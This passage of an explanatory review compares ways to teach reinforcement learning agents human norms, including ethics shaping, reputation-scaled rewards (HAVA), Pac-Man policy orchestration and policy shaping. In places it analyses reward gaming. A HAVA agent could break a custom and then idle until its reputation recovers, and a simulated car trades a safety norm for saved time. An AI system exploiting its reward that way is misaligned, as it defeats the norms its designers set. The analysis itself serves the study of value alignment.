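The robot also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. Wu and Lin explain that reinforcement learning passes the value of a bonus back to earlier steps, which lets the robot plan a route past several babies. The simulated people reacted only to babies next to them and otherwise wandered at random. The robot's higher count shows that it can build a plan from local examples, which imitation alone would not do, but a real person crossing the room would also plan ahead.

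In *Driving and Avoiding*, the agent drives a car on a five-lane road, moving faster than the other traffic. It can steer left, steer right or go straight. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for going straight. Badly injured cats, which represent injured people, lie in some lanes, and hitting them does not affect the task reward. The agent sees its own lane and the distance to the nearest car and the nearest cat in its own and neighbouring lanes. With shaping, the agent hit significantly fewer cats than without it, while its total reward and number of collisions did not differ significantly.

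Wu and Lin conclude that ethics shaping can resolve conflicts between performance and ethics, but their simulated drivers make that conclusion less secure. The drivers avoided cats first and collisions second, and avoiding collisions was also the agent's main task. The human policy therefore contained useful information about the task, which may have offset some of the performance lost by avoiding cats. The method is meant to work with data from people who have other goals, and such data might not help with the task. The researchers also chose the order of priorities, and real drivers might rather hit an animal than another car.

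In *Driving and Rescuing*, the obstacles are elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic. The car rescues them instantly by driving through their position. Rescuing people is harder than avoiding cats because there is only one way to reach a person, while there are several ways to avoid a cat. The task also tests the other half of the formula, since the agent has to learn what to do rather than what to avoid.

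The agent with shaping rescued far more people and had about the same number of collisions, but its total reward was slightly lower. This is the clearest drop in task performance in the three experiments. Wu and Lin attribute it to the lane changes that rescues require. Each change gives up the 0.5 points for going straight, so 40 changes lose as many points as one collision.

Wu and Lin add that ethics shaping makes exploration less dangerous, since agents receive penalties while they are learning and make fewer unethical choices overall. It cannot prevent the early ones, because SARSA updates the value of an action only after the agent has taken it. The robot therefore has to step on a baby before it learns not to. That is harmless in a simulation, but a robot in a real shop would need some other protection while it learned.

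Wu and Lin present their results as learning curves averaged over 150 or 1,000 runs, without a table of figures. The curves show the direction of the effects clearly, but their sizes are hard to compare with those in other studies. For agents with and without shaping, Wu and Lin report the best performance across the settings they tried, including the weights c_n and c_p. To judge which weights are best for ethics, a designer has to count the babies and cats that the agents hurt. A designer who can count violations can usually penalise them directly, but none of the experiments includes an agent with hand-written penalties. The experiments therefore don't show whether ethics shaping does better than such penalties, or whether a designer could set its weights without first listing the harms.

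All three tasks also fit the assumption that the right choice does not depend on the agent's goal. Avoiding a baby is right whether the agent is fetching milk or just passing through. The robot carrying a defibrillator through the queue breaks that assumption, yet it would receive the same penalty of 3.82 c_n for pushing as a robot delivering a parcel.

### Later tests in similar worlds

In *AMULED*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026) rebuilt the milk and rescue tasks with a different learning algorithm and shaping reward, so their results test the general idea rather than replicate Wu and Lin's formula. They first trained an agent on the task alone, then trained it further with a reward for each action equal to the probability that a simulated, rule-following person would take it. A KL penalty kept the agent close to its original task policy, whereas Wu and Lin use KL divergence to measure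 the agent's distance from the human policy.

The milk task used an 8 by 8 grid with 11 babies, five of them crying, and a shortest route of 14 steps. Dubey and colleagues also trained agents with hand-written ethical rewards, a comparison the original study lacked. A fourth group of agents learned from a language model's judgements, which combined five ethical theories. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

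| Source of the ethical reward | Sleeping babies disturbed | Crying babies comforted | Steps to the milk | People rescued | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Simulated people | 1.5 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Hand-written rewards | 0.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 0.6 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 2.0 |

Feedback from simulated people reduced the number of disturbed babies and increased the number of rescues, as in Wu and Lin's experiments. But the agent comforted fewer crying babies than before, possibly because its detours around sleeping ones took it past fewer of them. Its collisions also quadrupled, whereas Wu and Lin found little difference. The new reward has no thresholds, so it influenced every decision, not only those on which nearly everyone agrees. That might explain the larger increase in collisions,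 but the algorithm and the agent's view of the road also changed.

The hand-written rewards worked perfectly in the milk task, where the agent gained 1 for each crying baby and lost 1 for each sleeping one. A designer doesn't need human data in a world with two simple harms that a program can detect. In the driving task, the agent received 400 points for each rescue and 20 for staying in lane. It rescued nearly twice as many people as the agent that learned from simulated people, but it collided three times as often and changed lanes 167 times in 300 steps. These weights were only one attempt, and others might have done better, but the result supports Wu and Lin's argument that ethical rewards are hard to set by hand once they conflict with the task.

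In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the study, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) add that the agent rescued fewer people than the simulated humans who supplied its feedback. In Wu and Lin's milk task, by contrast, the agent did better than its human examples. Dubey and colleagues also warn that human samples may be too sparse when a task has many states and actions.

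In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) combined a task reward with a reward for helping people, which they learned by inverse reinforcement learning. In their emergency task, an agent earns points for standing at a fire extinguisher while six lost people need an escort. They learned the helping reward from 50 simulated demonstrations, then kept it fixed and adjusted its weight using answers about which of two attempts was better. After ten answers, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher.

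A fixed reward does not fade as the agent improves, so the agent has no reason to return to its old behaviour. It also makes loops a greater danger, but Peschl and colleagues avoided the problem posed by the crying babies in a second task. In that task, the state shows who still needs help, and a person's square becomes empty once the agent has helped them. The method requires more specific data than ethics shaping, however. The demonstrations for the emergency task came from an agent trained to save as many people as possible, whereas Wu and Lin wanted to rely on people going about their day.

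## Scaling the task reward by a record of compliance

Ethics shaping adds a bonus or penalty to the task reward, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh either. Varys and colleagues, who trained the simulated car at a junction, instead multiply the task reward by a number between 0 and 1, which they call the agent's *reputation*. It falls as soon as the agent breaks a norm and recovers slowly afterwards. An agent with a reputation of 0 gets no reward for reaching its goal. They named the method HAVA, for Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment, because it combines written rules with customs learned from data.

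### Rules, customs and reputation

In each state, HAVA uses written rules, such as speed limits, to determine which actions are permitted, and a model trained on human trajectories to determine which are customary. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one instead. The agent can take actions that aren't customary, but doing so lowers its reputation.

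The loss depends on d, the distance from the chosen action to the nearest action in the set. For each set, the alignment of an action is

alignment = max[(τ − d)/τ, 0]

Here τ is a tolerance, not the temperature of a Boltzmann policy. If drivers at some point on the road choose speeds between 30 and 40 km/h and τ is 1 km/h, a speed of 40.4 km/h has an alignment of 0.6 with custom. Any speed of 41 km/h or more has an alignment of 0.

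Let δ be the lower of the two alignments, one with the rules and one with custom. At each step the reputation w becomes

w ← min[w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ]

A breach immediately lowers the agent's reputation to δ, and the speed of recovery depends on α, HAVA's main blending weight. The lower α is, the longer a breach reduces the agent's rewards. Recovery is slowest when the reputation is near zero. At α = 0.1, an agent needs four steps to recover from a reputation of 0.6 and 45 to recover from 0.

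The task reward r then becomes

w × r, if r is zero or positive

(2 − w) × r, if r is negative

The second line is needed because multiplying a loss by a small number would shrink it. A robot that loses 1 point per step could then lose fewer points by misbehaving.

### One breach, step by step

Suppose the delivery robot pushes through the queue, against custom. When actions are separate options, as they are here, Varys and colleagues set the reputation to 0 after any breach. If the robot then complies and α is 10, its reputation recovers in four steps.

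| Step | Reputation | A reward of 10 becomes | A loss of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| First step after it | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Second | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Third | 0.134 | 1.34 | 1.87 |
| Fourth | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Varys and colleagues print 0.141 for the third step, but their equations give 0.134, the value behind their own worked example.

Pushing used to earn the robot 7 points. Now the robot loses 2 points for the push and almost 2 for the next step. Its reputation is 0.012 when it delivers the parcel, which reduces the 9 points for that step to 0.1. The total is −3.9, so walking round is still better if it takes fewer than 14 steps.

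The robot loses much less from a breach when its reputation has time to recover. If the counter were two steps further on, the robot would deliver with a full reputation and would lose 3.9 points for pushing, instead of 10.9. The penalty therefore depends heavily on how soon a reward follows the breach, which has little to do with how much harm the breach did.

### Three routes across a lawn

Varys and colleagues illustrate the effect of α on a grid of 49 squares, nine of which are lawn. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every other step loses 1 point. The rules forbid leaving the grid, and custom forbids walking on the lawn. The table gives the return from three routes, with γ = 0.99.

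| α | Steps to recover | Short route, worst breach | Middle route, lesser breach | Route avoiding the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

At α = 10 the short route is best. It would earn about 90 points without the weighting, and it loses only a few because the agent's reputation has recovered to 1 by the time it reaches the goal. At α = 5 the agent finishes the same route with a reputation of 0.26 and collects about a quarter of the prize. The middle route is then best until α falls to 1.2, when it also ends too soon for the agent's reputation to recover fully.

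The route that avoids the lawn earns 67 at every value of α. Varys and colleagues therefore suggest that a designer lower α until a route that respects custom earns the highest return, then stop, because lowering it further would not change that route's return.

The agent could also cross the lawn, step back and forth on ordinary squares until its reputation recovers, and only then enter the goal. By HAVA's equations, adding two such steps to the short route earns about 81 points at α = 5, more than any route in the table. At α = 1, adding six steps earns about 70, which is still more than the route avoiding the lawn earns. Varys and colleagues say that avoiding the lawn is always optimal when α is 1.2 or below, but this is true only among the three routes they compared.

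An agent could learn this trick because its reputation is part of the state it observes. In this grid, a somewhat lower α makes waiting unprofitable, since the agent loses nearly 2 points on each step it takes with a low reputation. In a task with no time penalty, it would lose much less by waiting.

### The junction

The main experiment uses the SUMO traffic simulator. The agent drives west to east across a busy junction, where a car going north to south has priority. About ten times a second, the agent chooses one of 11 options for speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. Every two metres it earns 10 points plus the average of its last three speeds, and it loses 1 point at all other steps, so it scores more by driving fast.

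The written rules are a 50 km/h limit and the safety model of the simulator, SUMO. According to *Car-Following-Models*, a page of SUMO's documentation, the safe speed accounts for the vehicle ahead and the right of way. The customs are the range of speeds that simulated drivers choose, with a tolerance of 1 km/h. Varys and colleagues also trained one agent with only the rules and another with only the customs.

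| Driver | Time steps to cross | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217 to 225 | Sometimes speed, then stop to give way |
| HAVA, α = 10 or 0.5 | About 200 | Obeys the rules but departs from custom |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | About 225 | Obeys the rules and waits about as long as the humans |
| Written rules only | 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned customs only | About 160 | Speeds, then crosses without stopping |

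The agent with only the customs accelerated and sped like the simulated drivers. It slowed down before the junction, but crossed in breach of the safety rules. The simulated drivers do stop there, so the data contained the right behaviour, but the agent was free to depart from it. The time it saved apparently outweighed the temporary loss of reputation. The researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection for this agent. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can trade away a safety norm when the only deterrent is a reduced reward, even if the norm is in the data.

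### How closely the car matched the drivers

Varys and colleagues count a policy as aligned if it obeys the rules and, wherever rules and customs are compatible, a statistical test finds no significant difference between its trajectories and the human ones. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. The p-value for HAVA and the simulated drivers was 0.42, above their cut-off of 0.05. They write that this proves the two are statistically indistinguishable.

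A p-value of 0.42 means only that the test found no clear difference. This can happen because there is no meaningful difference, or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Under Varys and colleagues' definition, recording fewer drives would make an agent more likely to count as aligned.

Tomek and colleagues recommend choosing the largest difference that would not matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. HAVA's tolerance of 1 km/h is a natural choice for that difference. The car departed from the customary speeds by 0.8 km/h on average, with a median of 0. These figures are more informative than the p-value, although the average is given without a margin of error and includes some larger departures.

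The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes that observations are independent. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, describe using it on data where each value depends on earlier ones as a common misapplication. A car's speed is this kind of data, since it changes little in a tenth of a second. Varys and colleagues tested ten policies from the end of training and report a p-value of about 10^−239 for the difference between the rules-only agent and the drivers. Counting each drive as one observation could not produce a p-value that small, so they must have counted moments within drives separately. Comparing pooled speeds also ignores their order, so a car that drove at the right speeds in the wrong places could pass the test.

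Varys and colleagues chose α = 0.1 after the cars trained with α = 10 and α = 0.5 finished too early to look human. Because they chose the setting partly for the cars' resemblance to the human drivers, that resemblance is weaker as an independent result.

### Seven and a half seconds

HAVA took 50% longer to cross than the rules-only agent, a difference of 75 steps or about 7.5 seconds, because it drove like the simulated humans. Much of the delay probably came from waiting at the junction, which the rules-only agent avoided by accelerating hard. Gentle acceleration may make passengers more comfortable and the car more predictable to others, but some of the delay may be human inefficiency with no benefit to anyone. The experiment cannot distinguish these because it measured how closely the agent resembled the drivers, not how its driving affected other people.

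The simulated drivers' slowness also came from the settings of SUMO's default Krauss model. *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model* (Erdmann and Wagner, 2025) explains that each car takes the lowest of three speeds: the highest it can reach by accelerating, the highest that is safe, and its own maximum. The model then subtracts a random amount to imitate imperfect driving. A higher acceleration setting would have made the simulated drivers faster and probably reduced the loss in task performance.

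The safety rules came from the same model, so customs and safety rules were likely to agree at the junction. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about places where people habitually drive dangerously. The main conflict was over the speed limit, which Varys and colleagues added by hand.

Following norms can also improve task performance, as it did in the crossing game that Yang and colleagues studied. Success in that game depended on coordinating with another player, whereas the junction task rewards only one car's progress.

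### Why keep rules apart from customs

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue for combining written rules with learned values, which have complementary weaknesses. They note that regulators can inspect rules, but designers struggle to define something as open-ended as harm, and rules can contradict one another. Learning can pick up preferences that people find hard to put into words, but it offers no guarantees, and someone who tampers with the data can corrupt the result.

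HAVA gives written rules priority over customs, which is most useful when wrongdoing is common. In Britain, the Department for Transport (2025) found that 43% of cars broke the limit on free-flowing 30 mph roads in 2024. A method that penalises only rare actions would not penalise speeding on those roads, but a written limit prevents it however many drivers speed. The limit also applies during training, whereas the milk-fetching robot had to step on a baby before it could learn not to. Someone who tampered with the recordings could change the customs learned from them, but could not make a forbidden action available.

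The designer still has to write the mandatory rules, and custom protects less strongly against any harm those rules omit. Contradictory rules could also leave no permitted action. Tennant and colleagues describe a "normative supervisor", a program that uses logical rules to filter an agent's options and offers a less strictly filtered set when no option fully complies. HAVA's equations include no such fallback.

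Rules also take priority only in determining what the car does, so obeying them can still reduce its reward. Suppose everyone drives at 55 to 60 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. The car stays at 50, which is 5 km/h below the customary range, so its reputation is 0 and it earns nothing for progress. Varys and colleagues intend the penalty to push the agent towards behaviour that satisfies both rules and customs, but no speed on this road satisfies both. The car obeys the law but receives no positive reward that could teach it to drive well there.

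HAVA depends entirely on the recorded behaviour in situations the rules do not cover, so the agent can also learn habits that are lawful but antisocial. For example, some drivers speed up to close a gap whenever another car tries to merge. If the rules do not forbid this and the learned range includes those drivers' speeds, the agent can do the same and keep a reputation of 1.

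## Switching between a human-derived policy and a reward-maximising policy

Ethics shaping and HAVA each train a single policy on an altered reward. Noothigattu and colleagues instead train two policies for Pac-Man and add an *orchestrator*, a program that selects which one acts at each step. A shorter version of the work appeared as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

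One policy, the task policy, is trained on the game's own score. The other is the *constrained policy*. To build it, the researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations, then train an agent on that reward.

The task policy can take over where human demonstrations are unskilled or missing, even though the constrained policy looks like the safer choice for every step. People who show an agent what to avoid may not be good at its task, and some places are too dangerous or too dull for anyone to demonstrate in.

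### How the orchestrator learns

The orchestrator is a *contextual bandit*, a bandit that receives information (the context) before each choice that affects which option is best. Here the options are the two policies, and the context is a short list of numbers describing the current state. The orchestrator predicts each policy's payoff as a weighted sum of those numbers, and it has to learn the weights.

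The orchestrator learns the weights by *Thompson sampling*. For each policy, it stores its best estimate of the weights and how uncertain that estimate is. At every step, it draws random weights from each policy's plausible range and picks the policy that would give more reward if those weights were true. A rarely tried policy has a wide range, so the orchestrator sometimes draws weights that favour it and chooses it. As the orchestrator gains experience, the ranges narrow and its choices vary less.

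The payoff combines both rewards:

payoff = λ [r_C + γ V_C(s′)] + (1 − λ) [r_R + γ V_R(s′)]

Here r_R is the game's reward for the step, and r_C is the reward inferred from the demonstrations. V_R(s′) and V_C(s′) are the expected returns from the next state under each reward if the matching policy acts from then on. They are needed because a step's effects may come much later. The orchestrator always uses the task policy when the blending weight λ is 0, and always uses the constrained policy when λ is 1.

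Each training step runs in this order:

1. Draw weights for both policies.
2. Predict both payoffs from the context and pick the policy with the higher one.
3. Take the action that this policy chooses.
4. Observe the next state and the two rewards, and compute the payoff.
5. Update the estimate for the policy that acted.

For the delivery robot at the queue, the task reward is 7 for pushing and 6 for walking round. The recordings implied a penalty of about 3.1 for pushing, so the human-derived reward is 3.9 for pushing and still 6 for walking round. With λ at 0.5, the blended reward for pushing is 5.45, which is below the 6 for walking round, so the orchestrator learns to use the human policy at the queue. With λ at 0.2, the blended reward for pushing is 6.38, so the orchestrator keeps using the task policy.

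The formula is flawed because each V is calculated as if one policy will act from the next step onwards, even though the orchestrator may switch policies. In Pac-Man, V_R can include points for ghosts that the agent will never eat because the constrained policy is about to take over.

### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The agent has to learn the norm of not eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from about 2,170 to about 1,370.

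Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the reward inferred from their 100 simulated demonstrations to about the same overall size as the game's own reward. On that scale, eating a ghost loses roughly 930 points, winning earns about 53, and eating a dot earns less than 3.

Over 100 games, the task policy averaged 1,675.86 points. The constrained policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.52 points, so following the norm lowered the average score by 24%.

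The researchers then trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of several values of λ. At 0.215 and below, the agent ate many ghosts. At 0.22 and above, it ate almost none, because the weighted penalty for eating a ghost exceeded the weighted points. At moderate values above this threshold, the orchestrator used the task policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to the constrained policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back. This is sensible, since the agent can break the norm only while a ghost is scared.

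However, the designers had made this pattern easy to find, because the context contained only a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. For an agent in a shopping centre, a designer would have to work out which facts show that a norm applies, and that is much of the work of writing the rule.

The orchestrator also had little room to improve the score, because the constrained policy was already within 102 points of the ceiling on average. That policy scored well because its demonstrations came from an agent trained on the full game score plus a penalty for eating ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues plot the orchestrator's scores as a curve but don't state them, so any improvement is hard to judge. Wu and Lin proposed using human data from people with other goals, which the Pac-Man study did not test. Switching should help more in that case, since a policy learned from shoppers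 would be poor at deliveries.

### Merging the data, the rewards or the policies

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two other stages at which a designer could merge the goals. At the data stage, the designer records the task policy's behaviour, pools those recordings with the human demonstrations, and infers one reward from the mixture. At the reward stage, the designer infers a reward from the human demonstrations alone, adds it to the task reward, and trains one policy on the sum. All three approaches need a blending weight. The table applies them to the queue with equal weights, assuming each policy follows the Boltzmann rule at the robot's temperature.

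| Stage | What happens at the queue | Chance of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The pooled recordings imply a penalty of about 1.08 for pushing | 0.455 |
| Reward | Half the human penalty, about 1.55, counts against pushing | 0.23 |
| Policy | The orchestrator hands control to the human policy | 0.01 |

If the robot always took its best action, it would walk round in all three cases. The larger difference is that an agent trained on merged rewards can plan a whole route that serves both goals, whereas two separately trained policies each plan as if they would always control the agent.

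Suppose walking round the queue takes eight steps and pushing through it takes three. The human policy takes one step round. If the orchestrator then detects no norm at stake and hands back control, the task policy will turn the robot round, because going back and pushing through takes four steps and carrying on takes seven. The robot could go back and forth indefinitely.

Noothigattu and colleagues did not test the three approaches against one another, but related work suggests that early merging helps with planning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) compared two agents in a simulated world with a bridge, one trained on merged rewards and one that strictly ranked its duties. The agent trained on merged rewards learned that it could reach a person in time without leaving immediately.

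Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, found the opposite kind of failure. They added a rule-based filter, the normative supervisor, to an already trained Pac-Man policy. Pac-Man won 13.9% of its games when forbidden to enter squares containing capsules, compared with about 91% when forbidden to eat ghosts. One reason was that the policy kept ranking the blocked move first. Its second choice was sometimes to stand still, which Pac-Man sometimes did until a ghost caught it. An orchestrator avoids this problem because the constrained policy provides its own course of action.

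### Whether switching is easier to inspect

Noothigattu and colleagues chose to merge at the policy stage because it makes the agent easier to interpret. A designer can see which policy is acting at any moment and, because the context is so simple, why the orchestrator chose it. They contrast this with Wu and Lin's method, which produces a single policy in which ethical and task objectives cannot be told apart.

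Switching between policies makes faults easier to find. If the robot pushes someone, a log shows whether the orchestrator did not select the human policy or the human policy produced the push. The first fault calls for a better context or a higher λ, and the second for better demonstrations. The designer can also change λ without retraining either policy.

But a reader cannot tell from the log why the agent took an action. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the two policies may be hard to interpret. Neufeld and colleagues object that the ethical reasoning remains partly implicit, that the agent does not justify its choices, and that the method may become less transparent as norms grow more complex. If ten norms were in force, a log entry showing that the constrained policy was acting would not identify which norm led to the action.

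Neufeld and colleagues' own supervisor uses written rules and keeps a fuller record. On the same maze, it limited two task policies to 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts eaten per game, with average scores of about 1,217 and 1,210. The constrained policy's figure of 0.03 represents three ghosts in 100 games, too few to show which method enforces the norm better. From the supervisor's log, however, the researchers found that nearly all the violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts. They then proved that only one other kind of position forces a violation. The supervisor still needs someone to write the norm down, which learning from demonstrations is meant to avoid.

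### Whether the constrained policy is ethical

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that there is no principled basis for calling the Pac-Man agent's behaviour moral. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what words such as "right", "good" and "reason" presuppose in any domain, including morality and self-interest.

The argument starts from the claim that calling an action right or wrong requires a moral standard. In reinforcement learning, the natural standard is a reward function for morality alone, and an action is morally right if it belongs to the policy that maximises that reward. The game's score is the equivalent standard for self-interest, so one can call the task policy rational. But the reward behind the constrained policy combines morality and self-interest, because it includes positive rewards for eating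 dots and winning as well as a penalty for eating ghosts. An agent that maximises it might accept a small risk of eating a ghost in order to win, and one cannot tell from the reward whether that is a moral judgement or greed.

Knoks and Slavkovik print the weight for winning as ten times its actual value, which exaggerates the mixing. The objection still holds, since it requires only that the task has some weight. They concede that Noothigattu and colleagues only imply, and do not state, that the constrained policy is ethical.

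The best reply is to separate the two parts. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, assume that demonstrators maximise

R_C = R_N − R_R

where R_N is the known task reward and R_R is a penalty for breaking constraints. They hold R_N fixed and infer only the penalty that best explains the demonstrations. The penalty contains nothing of the task, so it could serve as the separate standard that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for. It is also on the same scale as the task reward. In tests on random grids, the method rarely found constraints that did not exist.

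The reply works only if the demonstrators were doing the agent's task. If they were window-shopping, the method would infer a penalty for walking fast. A separate penalty is also not necessarily a moral one, since people avoid physical effort too, such as carrying forty kilos upstairs. Knoks and Slavkovik's own test doesn't distinguish moral rewards from other separate rewards either. They discuss a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which the "ethical" reward for killing three people is 3 in one possible state. They find the moral theory behind it very odd, but they count the separate reward as a strength because it gives moral words something to refer to.

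One can defend the method more modestly by not calling the policy "ethical". Knoks and Slavkovik accept that researchers who stipulate a set of norms have a clear criterion for compliance. Noothigattu and colleagues stipulated that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, then counted the ghosts it ate. Those counts measure compliance with that norm whether or not one calls the policy ethical. The objection therefore undermines the description of the agent as moral much more than it undermines the method.

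### Actions that neither policy would choose

Switching can produce a route that neither policy would have taken alone, but every action still comes from one policy or the other. Suppose the robot can also ask people to make room. Asking scores 6.8 on the task reward, slightly less than pushing, and 5.5 on the human side, slightly less than walking round. With equal weights it scores 6.15, more than either alternative. But if each policy takes its own best action, the robot never asks, whichever policy the orchestrator chooses. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest more sophisticated ways of mixing policies as future work, and Ghasemi and Crowley propose an orchestrator that could select or blend ethical sub-policies. The same limit applies to choosing between whole agents, as in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026), where an orchestrator assigns each task according to expected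 reward minus λ times an alignment cost.

An earlier system from some of the same researchers can choose the middle option, because it scores every option on both criteria. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, built the film recommender that Rossi and Mattei describe. In a first phase, a teacher tells the agent whether each film it proposes is allowed. In the second, the agent sees only users' ratings and recommends the option with the highest value of

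σ × predicted reward + (1 − σ) × predicted acceptability

The weight σ is the reverse of λ, so at σ = 1 only the reward counts. Balakrishnan and colleagues used real film ratings but assigned the users' ages at random and invented the rules about which genres suited which ages. After 100,000 teaching examples, the agent broke no rules in 50,000 recommendations at σ = 0.25. It broke them 212 times at 0.5, about 2,400 times at 0.75 and more than 27,000 times at 1. As σ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the average reward lost per recommendation relative to the best possible choice fell from 0.222 to 0.181. The trade-off was much more gradual than in Pac-Man.

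The same setting was less safe in a second test, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers added a rule that patients with two invented features should receive no dose. The agent earned rewards only for prescribing the correct dose, so it could earn a reward for those patients only by breaking the rule. At σ = 0.25, after 50,000 teaching examples, the agent made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 decisions.

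Averaging the two policies' probabilities may not favour a compromise, although adding their scores can. Glazier and colleagues give an example with three actions, to which the task policy assigns probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The middle action gets 1/3 at any weighting, and one of the others always gets at least as much. People tend to prefer such compromises. To reproduce this preference, they used a psychological model in which attention moves back and forth between the two policies while preferences build up. On 100 random grids, an agent using this model took shorter routes and broke fewer constraints than one using a weighted average. The demonstrations in that test came from an optimal policy, so it remains unclear whether the agent makes trade-offs as people do.

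## Combining action probabilities with a model of human moral judgement

An orchestrator selects one of the two policies at each step. *Policy shaping* instead uses a second source of advice to change the agent's action probabilities directly. The task reward can stay the same, and some versions work on an agent that is already trained.

### Averaging and multiplying

At the queue, the task policy pushes with probability 0.9 and the human policy with probability 0.01. An equal average gives 0.455. The designer could also multiply the two probabilities for each action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

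Pushing: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

Walking round: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

P(push) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 0.083

The product of two probabilities is small if either one is small, so a low probability from one policy can nearly rule out an action that is likely under the other. An equally weighted average is at least half the larger probability, even if the other is zero. To reduce the probability of pushing to 0.083 by averaging, the designer would have to give the human policy about 92% of the weight, and the robot would then make few deliveries.

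The table shows how the two rules behave when the inputs change.

| Task policy pushes | Human policy pushes | Equal average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

In the third row, the human policy has no preference, so the product leaves the task policy unchanged, but the average makes the robot's actions more random. An equal average is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which policy chooses each action, so the robot chooses about half its actions at random even when nothing ethical is at stake.

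The last row shows a weakness of the product. If the temperature of the robot's Boltzmann policy fell from 0.455 to about 0.145, the same Q-values would make it push with probability 0.999. This would outweigh the human policy, and the robot would push 91% of the time. The human policy can therefore veto an action only if it is more certain than the robot's policy.

Griffith and colleagues, whose estimator Wu and Lin borrowed, multiply the two policies, which they point out is the optimal way, by Bayes' rule, to combine probabilities from independent sources. Control Sharing, a rival method they tested, is closer to averaging, since it follows the teacher's preferred action with a certain probability and the agent's own policy otherwise. They scored each method by its gain over an agent with no teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, multiplying gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and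 Control Sharing gained 0.34. When the teacher labelled only one action in ten, multiplying made almost no difference, while Control Sharing did much worse than an agent with no teacher. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they tuned Control Sharing for the first case and kept the same settings for the second.

The argument from Bayes' rule doesn't carry over directly to ethics. In those games, both policies estimated which action was best for the task. At the queue, the task policy concerns what earns reward and the human policy concerns what people do, so they aren't evidence about the same question. Multiplying them is still reasonable if a designer wants actions to be acceptable under both policies.

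### From human behaviour to moral judgement

The main studies of this approach replace the human policy with a moral classifier trained on labelled text, rather than estimating how people behave.

This avoids some of the problems with recordings. A classifier can label speeding as wrong even if nearly everyone speeds, and it can assess an emergency that was never recorded. But its judgements depend on whose labels it learned from and how someone describes the action. The designer also has to convert the classifier's score for each action into a form that can be combined with a policy. The studies do this in different ways, and the choice matters a great deal.

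### A classifier trained on a children's comic

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children manners. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the strip's examples are already labelled. The classifier had reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic and about 84% on two other collections of text. It gives any description of an action one score for approval and another for disapproval.

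The researchers built three small worlds in which an agent reads about its surroundings and chooses from a list of commands. They paid 50 people to describe the actions in their own words, and kept three descriptions of each action for the classifier to evaluate.

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or annoy teammates on the way. Neither affects the reward.
- In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking questions and persuading the robbers to surrender.
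- In Clerk World, a post office worker earns rewards for stamping forms. Whenever the worker helps or talks to someone, one of the forms loses its reward.

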